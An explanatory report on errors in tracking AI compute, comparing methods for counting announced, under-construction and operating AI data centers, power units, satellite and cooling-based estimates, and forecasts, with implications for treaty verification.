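# Announced but unbuilt AI data centers as a source of error in compute tracking

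## What trackers count, and the steps from announcement to working chips

AI compute tracking means estimating how much computing power exists for artificial intelligence, where it is and who controls it. Most of that power is in data centers, which are large buildings that house specialized chips and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Trackers therefore follow data centers, and much of what they read is about data centers that have not been built yet.

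The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi an announced capacity (capacity that someone has publicly promised, whatever its present state) of 5 gigawatts (GW) and reports the start of work on 1 GW. Sixteen months later, The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that builders were still working on that first gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts (MW) due to open before the end of 2026. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that the Emirati authorities were rethinking the other 4 GW and would probably spread it over several sites. G42, the Emirati firm in charge, replied that work was progressing as planned. A tracker that lists a single capacity for this campus could cite a reputable source for 5 GW, 1 GW or 200 MW.

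### Who counts, and what for

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps an open database of large AI data centers. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented the database as a resource for the public, researchers, policymakers and investors, who mostly want to know what exists now and what will exist soon. Epoch AI adds planned sites only after construction has begun.

Market analysts care more about next year. SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts to investors and equipment makers, estimates how much capacity cloud companies will have to rent out and how many chips they will buy to fill it. Its October forecast, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), counted 60 GW under construction and based its projections on building starts and signed leases. Others follow the whole pipeline, meaning all announced projects not yet operating. Sightline Climate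 (2026), a data firm, was tracking 190 GW of announcements in March.

Grid operators must commit to power lines before they know which projects will be built. *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty* (2026) argues that a correct total is not enough for this decision. Two sets of finished projects with the same total can congest different lines, so planners need each project's location and its probability of being built.

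Governments would most need a count of AI chips if they agreed to limit AI development. Computing hardware is physical, measurable and made in very few factories, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives these as reasons to base verification on compute, and lists the number of AI chips in use and their energy consumption among the things that parties could check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty that takes this approach. The treaty would ban AI training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require states to locate existing chips, track new ones and keep every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility.

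Under such a treaty, each state would first declare a baseline, the starting capacity from which the parties measure limits or cuts, and the others would then search for whatever it left out. In *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), most existing capacity comes under control through declarations made when states join, and detection is for the rest. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) borrows two terms from arms control for these checks. Completeness means accounting for every chip that could train a model, and correctness means that the known chips do only what their owners declared.

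An outside estimate that is too high or too low makes it harder to check whether a state's declaration is complete. Suppose a state truthfully declares 8 GW, but a rival working from press releases believes it has 11. The rival may accuse it of hiding 3 GW, or use its inspections on sites where nothing has been built. If the rival instead believes the state has 5 GW, the state can declare 5 and hide the other 3. States would check declarations with national technical means, which are their own satellites and other methods that don't require the other state's cooperation. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite images as good at detecting construction but poor at distinguishing AI data centers from others. To determine what is inside, states would have to use supplier records and inspections, which *Verifying International Agreements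 on AI* (2025) recommends alongside satellite images.

### The steps, in order

A successful project usually goes through ten steps: announcement, land acquisition, permits, grid connection request, signed power and lease contracts, groundbreaking, building shell, power connection, chip installation, and operation. Developers overlap the steps and sometimes change their order. A large campus can also have one building in operation while the site of the next is still bare ground.

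Some announced data centers produce nothing beyond a press release. The developer Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW project called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) found no news of the project since and no physical progress in satellite images. APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in June 2025, with a first phase planned for early 2026, while it was still looking for customers. Both are speculative projects, meaning proposals that lack a committed tenant, firm power, financing or permits.

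A land purchase is recorded in a deed or a real-estate filing, which is evidence that the buyer has spent some money. But Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that delivery of the data center can come more than four years after the purchase, and local governments can refuse to rezone the site.

Permits hold far more detail. Data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts, and because generators pollute, the developer normally needs an air-quality permit. The application gives the number and size of the generators, often with blueprints and a count of planned buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats generator capacity as a guide to a site's peak power, but cautions that the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup power than they draw. An application can also fail. For Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico, the developers applied to build two gas-fired power plants.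 They requested a limit for each plant just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Oracle withdrew both applications in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells instead.

In a grid request, a developer asks a utility or grid operator for permission to draw a stated load, which puts the project in the grid-connection queue. Operators have traditionally served requests in order of arrival (*From Grid to Chip*, 2026), so developers have a reason to file early. They also approach several utilities at once before settling on a location (*Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, 2026). A queue can therefore grow far beyond what its region could use. In Texas, data center requests total more than 420 GW, while peak demand is about 91 GW (*Machine learning-guided real-time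 AC optimal transmission switching*, 2026).

A signed contract gives a second party a stake in the project. A utility or fuel supplier commits to deliver, a tenant commits to pay rent, and listed companies report the bigger deals to investors. Contract dates still slip. Project Jupiter's gas agreement called for a pipeline to be in service by August 15, 2026. Then the state land office refused a right-of-way and federal regulators opened a full review, and Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of the site's first power to 2029. Oracle still told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

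Once construction starts, free Sentinel-2 satellite images are sharp enough to show cleared land and, later, roofs. Construction can still stop, as it did in January 2025 on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

A building shell is weak evidence of a data center, since warehouses have shells too. Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation. The cooling may be installed well after the walls go up. At a New Jersey site that DataOne built for the cloud company Nebius, the shell went up very quickly, and the target was 100 MW by the end of 2025. In a satellite image from December 15, the cooling for the second half of the first 50 MW building was still not in place, and only about 25 MW had power.

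A site is energized once it has a power connection and permission to draw from it. The visible signs are a finished substation with incoming lines, or generating equipment on the site. The grid may be the obstacle at this step. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026) gives a timeline of about two years for a campus and roughly five to ten for major grid upgrades, and *From Grid to Chip* mentions finished data centers that could not connect.

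Outside observers can't see the chips in a data center, so unless a company discloses what it installed, Epoch AI infers the chips from what the owner was buying and assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and use. Late or redesigned hardware can leave a powered hall empty. A site has operational capacity only once it is running work, when the building gives off steady heat that thermal cameras can detect. A site can also lose that capacity later. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

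### Units of power and computing

"One gigawatt" has at least two meanings in this field. IT power is the power available to the computing equipment itself. Total facility power adds cooling, power conversion losses and other overhead. The ratio between the two capacities is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for another value. Standard PUE compares energy used over a period and is usually slightly lower, because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

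A press release might promise a 1 GW facility without specifying which kind of power that is. The table shows how many H100 chips the facility could power under each interpretation. The calculation uses Parshall's rating of 1.28 kilowatts per chip for an H100 server and the 14% that Epoch AI adds for other IT equipment.

| Meaning of "1 GW" | IT power | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,000 MW | about 690,000 |
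| Total facility power, peak PUE 1.2 | 833 MW | about 570,000 |
| Total facility power, peak PUE 1.4 | 714 MW | about 490,000 |

A tracker who mistakes total facility power for IT power will overcount the chips by 20 to 40 percent, even if the source is accurate. Published figures for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, probably differ for this reason. Epoch AI lists the site at 824 MW of IT power, while *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* puts the capacity developed there at about 1.2 GW. At 1.4 times IT power, total facility power would be 1,154 MW, so the two figures may well describe the same buildings. Together, all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total facility power, a difference of 4.5 GW.

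Both figures are capacities. Actual consumption averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so electricity meter readings give a third figure.

Power is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. The usual remedy is to measure capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has 1,037 MW of IT power, more than Abilene, but it has 818,000 H100e to Abilene's 1,019,000.

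Sources define the H100 equivalent (H100e) differently. Epoch AI divides a site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, while Scher and colleagues define the H100e as 989 × 10^12 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The two definitions agree for the H100 because it runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. A chip with a different ratio would get two different scores, and anyone applying a treaty limit of 16 H100e would have to choose between them.

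### Five kinds of error

Estimates go wrong in five distinct ways:

- Counting the unbuilt: a tracker enters the Cloudburst site in Texas at 1.2 GW for 2026, when the developer promised only a 50 MW first phase that year.
- Counting one project twice: a developer asks two utilities for 500 MW each, builds one campus, and appears in the totals as 1 GW. The surplus filing is a duplicate request.
- Mixing units: a tracker adds Abilene's 1.2 GW of total facility power to New Carlisle's 1,037 MW of IT power.
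- Mistaking a late project for a dead one: a tracker strikes out the Nebius site in December 2025 because three quarters of its promised power is missing, and the first building is complete by February.
- Missing an unannounced project: Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers in Ohio only because it was looking for one of Meta's.

The press often confuses delayed projects with canceled ones. Sightline Climate warned in February 2026 that up to half of the year's projects could face delays. It was tracking nine cancellations at the time, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues complain that within months people were repeating the claim that half of that year's American capacity was canceled.

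All five fit into one line of arithmetic:

Estimate = true operational capacity + false inclusions − omissions

Trackers make false inclusions when they count unbuilt or duplicate projects, and omissions when they miss unannounced projects or write off a late project that later opens. A unit mistake can cause either error, depending on which measure of power the tracker mistook for another. The two kinds of error can cancel out in the total. A tracker who includes 3 GW of unbuilt projects and misses 3 GW of working chips will publish the right total, which may be good enough for an investor, but treaty inspectors using the same list would visit sites with no chips and miss the working ones.

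Every term in that line changes from month to month, so an estimate without a date can't be checked. Epoch AI gives an as-of date for each of the 576 entries in its construction timelines. Figures for how much a tracker covers also need dates. In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered 13 sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3, 2026, it covered 96 sites and an estimated 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten still used the 15% figure in July 2026.

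## The case for counting only what is visibly under construction

A tracker can keep most unbuilt projects out of an estimate by counting a data center only once construction starts. Supporters of this approach treat an announcement as a statement of intent that is easy to make or drop. Clearing land, putting on a roof and installing cooling units all cost money, and satellites can photograph the results. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* describes cleared land as the first sign that a developer has something at stake. SynMax sells forecasts based on weekly satellite images of 886 campuses, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

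A data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, shows why trackers distrust press releases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author had worked on Epoch AI's database, compares the developer's statements with images of the site. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, said it had broken ground on a 100 MW facility that would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. The first claim was accurate, as an image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows builders still laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but by then it had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

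Visible signs of construction differ in how much spending they prove. Epoch AI estimates that 1 GW of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. Digital Realty, one of the largest developers, spends 20 to 25 percent of its construction cost on a bare shell (Gittelsohn and Ma, *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power*, 2025). Applied to the $12 billion, that share puts a finished shell at roughly $2.4 to $3 billion, or 6 to 8 percent of the total. A shell costs far more than an announcement, but an owner who stopped there would still save most of the money. Chillers, generators and a substation are better evidence, though the chips, which are the biggest expense, can't be seen from outside.

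### Epoch AI's rule and procedure

Epoch AI includes a planned data center in its database only if it is under construction and the researchers think it has a significant chance of completion. They don't quantify "significant", so the rule involves some judgment as well as observation.

Stargate, the $500 billion program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, illustrates the rule. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed seven American sites with more than 9 GW of planned capacity, and six of them had a current capacity of zero. The planned figures still depended partly on company statements. At Lordstown, Ohio, land had been cleared, but no large data center was under construction. Epoch AI expected at most 0.3 GW there, citing OpenAI's announcement of a combined 1.5 GW for Lordstown and a site in Milam County, Texas.

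Epoch AI's researchers also start their search for sites with announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, but they treat an announcement only as a lead. When they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. If they can't find a site in images, they use AI tools to search for documents that give its address.

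The researchers then date the construction from free satellite images, which arrive about every three days, weather permitting. To count cooling units and their fans, they buy images with a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or better. They have only a handful of these for each site, including five for Abilene as of July 2026.

Permits can show a builder's plans, sometimes before there is anything to photograph, but local governments vary in what they publish and builders don't always keep to their permits. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data center, but the Federation of American Scientists reports that aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. If the turbines were of similar size, a tracker relying on the permit would have underestimated the power on the site by more than half.

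Company documents can supply information that images and permits lack. Crusoe, the developer of Abilene, published both the power capacity and the number of chips in its 2024 impact report. Epoch AI compares such disclosures with its own calculations. It had six estimates of Abilene's total facility power, some reported directly and others modeled from the cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. Even with six estimates, the total for eight buildings can vary by about 400 MW, from 1.1 to 1.5 GW, depending on which one is used.

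In September 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, told investors it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* already used 103 MW of IT power per building. Crusoe, the developer, had reported the same number earlier, so Oracle's statement confirms Crusoe's figure but is little evidence of how well anyone can read satellite images.

### How cooling equipment tests a claim

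In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that no image can show the chips, but defends broad estimates of capacity. Most such estimates start with the cooling. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a data center can't run more of them than it can cool.

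Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and estimates the capacity of each from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The estimate draws on the specifications of hundreds of products. The rest is one line:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google data center in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site gives a water flow that converts to about 212 MW.

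Visible equipment is sometimes enough to refute a claim. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data center, had reached 1 GW. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite imagery showed only 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site at 239 MW of IT power that month and 946 MW by mid-June. Estimating power from cooling equipment had also worked for the site's first cluster. The researchers counted 121 chillers in a September 2025 image, enough for about 200 MW, and SpaceX later reported about 210 MW in a filing to investors.

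Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the figure from Epoch AI's model, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference, such as a chip count, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same cases, so that range probably understates the error. Its more cautious figure is that 80 percent of estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power, or roughly 360 to 700 MW for a site estimated at 500 MW. This is precise enough to reject Musk's figure of a gigawatt, but not to decide whether a site has 400 MW or 500.

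The estimate also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which need a different model, and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. They knew this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned what the units were. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the one operating building at 369 MW of IT power. If the wrong model had given 500 MW, the researchers might have had no reason to doubt it.

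Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, but they have no obvious fans outside. The cooling model doesn't cover them, so the researchers rely on roofs, generators, permits and company statements. By default they assume that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if power or cooling equipment is missing. This rule worked at a site in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the first seven buildings there were operating by June 2025, because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. That October the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which fits seven buildings.

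Such rules of thumb also mix forecasts into figures that look like observations. New Carlisle's current 1,037 MW includes 127 MW for two buildings that the researchers assume began operating in October 2026, although the last high-resolution image dates from June. Abilene's 824 MW includes 206 MW for two buildings for which Oracle had given no opening date. The researchers inferred that they opened in November from the pace of earlier buildings.

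### Forecasts compared with outcomes

When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it forecast that five sites would probably pass 1 GW of total facility power during 2026. Readers can check that forecast against Epoch AI's later entries for those sites, including *Meta Prometheus* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. The entries give IT power rather than total facility power, but the right-hand column is the same at any peak PUE between 1.25 and 1.4.

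| Site | Forecast for passing 1 GW | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | not reached, and not projected |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | during 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

All five forecasts were too early. The rule picked real projects, since every site is now operating and three reached a gigawatt within four months of the forecast date. Fairwater Atlanta, in Fayetteville, Georgia, was borderline from the start and has stopped at 636 MW of IT power. Part of the miss at Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, comes from a change in which buildings are counted. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded the removal of five ordinary data centers and a tent building, after an industry expert said they weren't AI facilities.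 That cut the site's projected capacity from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100e. The later dates are also Epoch AI's own estimates, so the comparison shows how far the researchers revised their view and is not an independent audit.

Vendors report better results for their own forecasts. SynMax took a list of 168 projects, compiled in September 2025, whose reported dates would have brought 11 GW online by the end of June 2026. Of that, 5.5 GW arrived on time. For 12 projects, the reported date was earlier than the first physically possible date in SynMax's satellite-based forecast, and 11 of the 12 were late. For another 39, the reported date fell between SynMax's earliest and median forecasts, and 79 percent of that capacity was late. The second result is less impressive than the first, since half the capacity on the whole list was late. SynMax also gives its accuracy at the median date as 69 percent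 in one place and close to 50 percent in another.

The most useful number in SynMax's test may be 5.3 GW, the capacity that came online by June 2026 from projects that weren't on the list, though SynMax doesn't advertise it as a result. In total, about 10 GW came online (SynMax's component figures add up to 10.8 GW), close to the 11 GW on the list. A tracker using that list would have got the total nearly right but about half the projects wrong. Several gigawatts went from unlisted to operating in less than ten months, and watching known sites more closely would not have found them.

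SemiAnalysis, whose forecasts also use satellite images, says it successfully predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. Its evidence is that CoreWeave's guidance gave the same figure, but guidance is itself a forecast. Companies also dispute what analysts infer from images. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* recounts a Financial Times report, based on SynMax data, that projects involving Microsoft and OpenAI would miss their deadlines by more than three months. The companies denied it. A better test will come soon, because SynMax expects 14 to 16 GW of new American capacity in 2026, while SemiAnalysis forecasts 21 GW. When SynMax made the comparison, land had not been cleared for about 2 GW of the 21.

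### Finished buildings with nothing running

Counting only what is visibly under construction excludes projects that nobody has started. It is much less useful for buildings that look finished but aren't working, which have misled careful trackers.

On March 24, 2026, a satellite image of Abilene showed Buildings 3 and 4 apparently complete. On April 17 Epoch AI counted them as operational, which brought its estimate for the site to 0.6 GW. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operating, enough for only the first two buildings. Epoch AI halved its estimate and moved its date for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. The image had shown fewer cars beside the new buildings than beside the old ones, a clue that the new ones were not yet operating. The gap between apparent completion and operation was longer at Fairwater in Wisconsin, where the cooling and generators at Building 1 looked complete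 from above in September 2025, but Microsoft dated the start of operation to April 2026.

Heat is better evidence of operation than a finished exterior. Meta's Prometheus site includes weatherproof tents, five of which looked structurally complete in May 2026. Epoch AI left them out of its count because construction was still under way around them and at the gas plant next door. On August 31, a drone filmed the site in infrared. The roof vents of four tents were bright, while those of two others were dark. The video also suggested that 69 percent of the gas plant's capacity was running, close to the share of tents with bright vents. Twelve more tents farther north looked finished but were waiting for a connection to their power plants, so a tracker who counted roofs and cooling units would have added all twelve.

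Those tents should wait months for power, and the last six should wait until 2028. In Santa Clara, California, the wait has already lasted years. Digital Realty applied to build a data center there in 2019, and in November 2025 Gittelsohn and Ma found the four-story, 430,000-square-foot building empty. A nearby building owned by Stack Infrastructure was also vacant. Each was meant to supply 48 MW. The city's utility needed a $450 million upgrade to serve them and other customers, which it expected to finish in 2028. Both owners had agreements with the utility, and Stack was advertising 12 MW for immediate lease, so the buildings were neither speculative nor wholly without power. But a tracker who assumed that a data center starts operating five months after its roof goes on would have been wrong by years. Epoch AI's exception for missing power equipment would help only if the shortage was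 visible on the site, and in Santa Clara much of the problem lay in the utility's wider network.

A building with power can also be partly empty. This is the main worry about Chinese data centers, where outsiders have fewer company disclosures to check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a campus in Inner Mongolia and judges whether buildings are operating by looking for water vapor above the cooling towers and colored smears in the image where fans are turning. These signs show that some equipment is running, but not how much. The planned sixth building can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips. For this building and the others, Epoch AI multiplies capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of occupied racks in the surrounding district. An estimate based on the buildings alone would therefore be about a third too high. However, the 76 percent is an average for the whole district, and Huawei's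 own halls may be fuller or emptier.

### What the rule leaves out

Omissions are probably the larger source of error. If Epoch AI's database covers 46 percent of global AI computing capacity, as its researchers estimate for December 3, 2026, the world has about 2.2 times the capacity listed, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 3.3 times. The estimate comes from comparing the database with chip sales, because neither satellite images nor the list of known sites can show how many sites are missing.

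The database leaves out some capacity by design. It is mostly limited to facilities that opened in 2024 or later, and the researchers look for the largest sites first. Data centers under 100 MW attract less news, but many of them together could hold a large amount of computing power. The Federation of American Scientists adds that small facilities may occupy existing commercial buildings with none of the usual signs, and doubts that analysts can find even large ones from images alone without some idea of where to look. Coverage outside the United States is still limited. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44 percent, with 86 sites. By December, newly added sites had raised it by only two percentage points, though the world's stock of chips was also growing.

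How far ahead this method can be used to forecast depends on how long data centers take to build. Among the sites in the original database, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. A campus that hasn't broken ground today is therefore unlikely to reach 1 GW within a year. This allows confident forecasts about what won't be built by a given date. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* predicted that no site would have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The same reasoning doesn't work for small data centers, as SynMax's 5.3 GW of latecomers suggests.

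Epoch AI says the rule limits most of its coverage of future capacity to the next two or three years, though its *Meta Hyperion* projects 2,064 MW of IT power by late 2029 at a Louisiana campus already under construction. Most of the data centers that will open in 2030 probably have no cleared land yet, so counting only visible construction would greatly underestimate that year's capacity. Plans can also change after construction starts. In Wisconsin, Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater and later regraded the land for a new nine-building design, which Epoch AI now expects to open in May 2028.

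## The case for weighting announcements by their chance of completion

The rule of counting only visible construction gives every project that hasn't broken ground a value of zero, so it guarantees an undercount of future capacity unless another error happens to offset it. The alternative is to count each project at its size times its probability of operating by a given date:

Expected capacity at date t = Σ (sizeᵢ × pᵢ(t))

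Here sizeᵢ is the planned capacity of project i, in the same unit for every project, such as megawatts of IT power; pᵢ(t) is the probability that project i is operating by date t; and Σ means adding up all the projects. Calling a project "likely to be built" isn't enough to fill in the formula, because a campus might have a 5 percent chance of operating by the end of 2026 and a 60 percent chance by 2030. Large campuses open one building at a time, so each phase needs its own entry.

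Utility Dive (2026) reports that American data center capacity exceeded 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16 percent above the forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF. The largest miss was in Texas, which had about 8.9 GW against a forecast of 7.4 GW. This doesn't directly test the rule of counting only sites under construction, because BloombergNEF didn't use that rule. It does show that capacity can exceed a cautious forecast even while delays are widely reported.

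### What sets the odds

Abandonment rates for past plans give a starting point for the weights. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a study by Federal Reserve economists, follows 1,711 American data center plans recorded since 2003 by Dodge Construction Network, a construction-data firm. Developers abandoned 33 percent of all the plans and 30 percent of the 169 worth more than $250 million. The economists count a plan as abandoned if construction hasn't started after 48 months, because about 95 percent of the projects that start do so within four years. Few developers give up once construction begins, and the economists treat that risk as zero. Plans in Dodge's files are probably further along than those known only from a press release, so a two-thirds chance of construction is likely too high for announcements in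 general.

A tracker can then adjust the odds for each project. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power supply and approved permits. Power can be the hardest to get, since the wait for a grid connection has reached seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Wang (2026) reports in *Data center outlook* that nearly half of the projects Sightline Climate follows hadn't disclosed a plan for power.

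A signed tenant gives the developer income to borrow against but doesn't guarantee that the project will open on time. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* calculates that another 10 GW of data centers with on-site power could open in 2027 if every project with a signed tenant kept to its schedule, but considers this unlikely. Equipment orders show that a developer has money as well as a plan. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that suppliers of on-site power systems now commonly ask for 10 to 15 percent of the price in advance. These signs overlap, because a developer without a tenant often lacks financing for that reason. A tracker who lowers the odds of completion separately for each missing sign will therefore set them too low.

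Latitude Media's *The data center boom has a newcomer problem* (2026) describes an analysis by Aurora Energy Research, an energy consultancy, that focuses on developers' track records. Aurora started with 780 GW of announced American projects, removed the more speculative ones and kept 277 GW. Of that, 145 GW comes from developers that have never operated a data center. Another 51 GW comes from "aggressive scalers", whose pipelines are 10 to 500 times their operating capacity. The remaining 81 GW comes from proven operators, whose pipelines are less than ten times their operating capacity.

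Aurora kept a project in its 277 GW total if it had a secured site, permits or just an active grid request. Developers file many requests for sites they never use, so the total is not a forecast. Oliver Kerr, who runs Aurora's North American business, discounts the dates promised by inexperienced developers but doesn't take their inexperience as proof that they will fail. For 145 GW of projects, changing the assumed chance of completion by ten percentage points changes the expected capacity by 14.5 GW, nearly a third of all US data center capacity at the end of 2025.

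Figures in BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) suggest that the discount should apply mainly before construction starts. Hyperscalers take an average of 3 years to prepare a project and 2.3 years to build it, while other developers take 5.7 and 2.7 years. A newcomer whose building is already under construction may therefore deserve almost the same odds of completion as Microsoft. DataOne, which had never built a data center in the United States, planned to finish the first building for Nebius in four months. It took ten or eleven, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still call very fast by industry standards.

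SemiAnalysis, where Knuhtsen and colleagues work, uses similar information but moves the weakest projects out of its near-term forecast to 2028 or later instead of weighting them. Its forecast of the capacity that hyperscalers will have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent in six months. A stable forecast can still be wrong, though, and leaving out many unlikely projects can omit substantial capacity. A hundred projects of 100 MW, each with a 10 percent chance of completion, have an expected capacity of 1 GW, which a cutoff would remove.

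### The 2026 shortfall under different definitions

During 2026, analysts published several estimates of how much of that year's planned capacity was under construction. Readers can easily miss that these estimates measured different things.

Sightline Climate counted 16 GW due worldwide in 2026 across roughly 140 projects, with about 5 GW under construction. The count covered sites above 50 MW announced since 2024. Bloomberg then published Sightline's figures for the United States, which Futurism (2026) summarized as 12 GW due, with a third under construction. In June, The Register reported much larger numbers from the investment bank Jefferies. ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, gives 24 GW due in the United States, with 12 GW under construction.

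| Source | Projects covered | Due in 2026 | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, February | World, above 50 MW, announced since 2024 | 16 GW | 5 GW (31%) |
| Sightline Climate, April | United States | 12 GW | about a third |
| Jefferies, June | United States | 24 GW | 12 GW (50%) |

Jefferies counted twice as much American capacity due in 2026 as Sightline did, and 50% more than Sightline counted worldwide. Sightline's cutoffs explain part of the gap, since they would exclude a 40 MW site or a campus announced in 2023. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that Sightline's list probably overrepresents large, well-publicized projects, which are the most likely to slip. They say the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, although that figure isn't comparable if it includes buildings due after 2026. Jefferies also made its count four months later,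 when more developers could have broken ground.

Jefferies' figure for 2025 is also higher than Sightline's. Sightline found that nearly 6 GW came online that year, as Axios reported, while BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery* gives Jefferies' figure as 8.9 GW. Jefferies probably counts a broader range of data centers in general.

A later report may repeat an earlier count rather than confirm it. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) covered an outlook from a firm called Currence. The outlook lists 777 projects totaling 190 GW, with 16 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction. All four numbers match Sightline's from February, so this is almost certainly the same count. A reader who took it for a new one would conclude that no developer had broken ground in five months.

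In October, EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) reported that developers may build about 35 percent of announced American capacity. That is a share of the whole pipeline, not of one year's openings, so it doesn't conflict with Jefferies' 50 percent. But EconoTimes names no source for the estimate and doesn't say by what date the capacity would be operating, so readers can't check it. Aurora's 277 GW is 35.5 percent of its 780 GW, although nothing in the article connects the two figures. If the estimate did come from Aurora, it would measure the share of capacity that passed a first screening, not the share that developers will finish.

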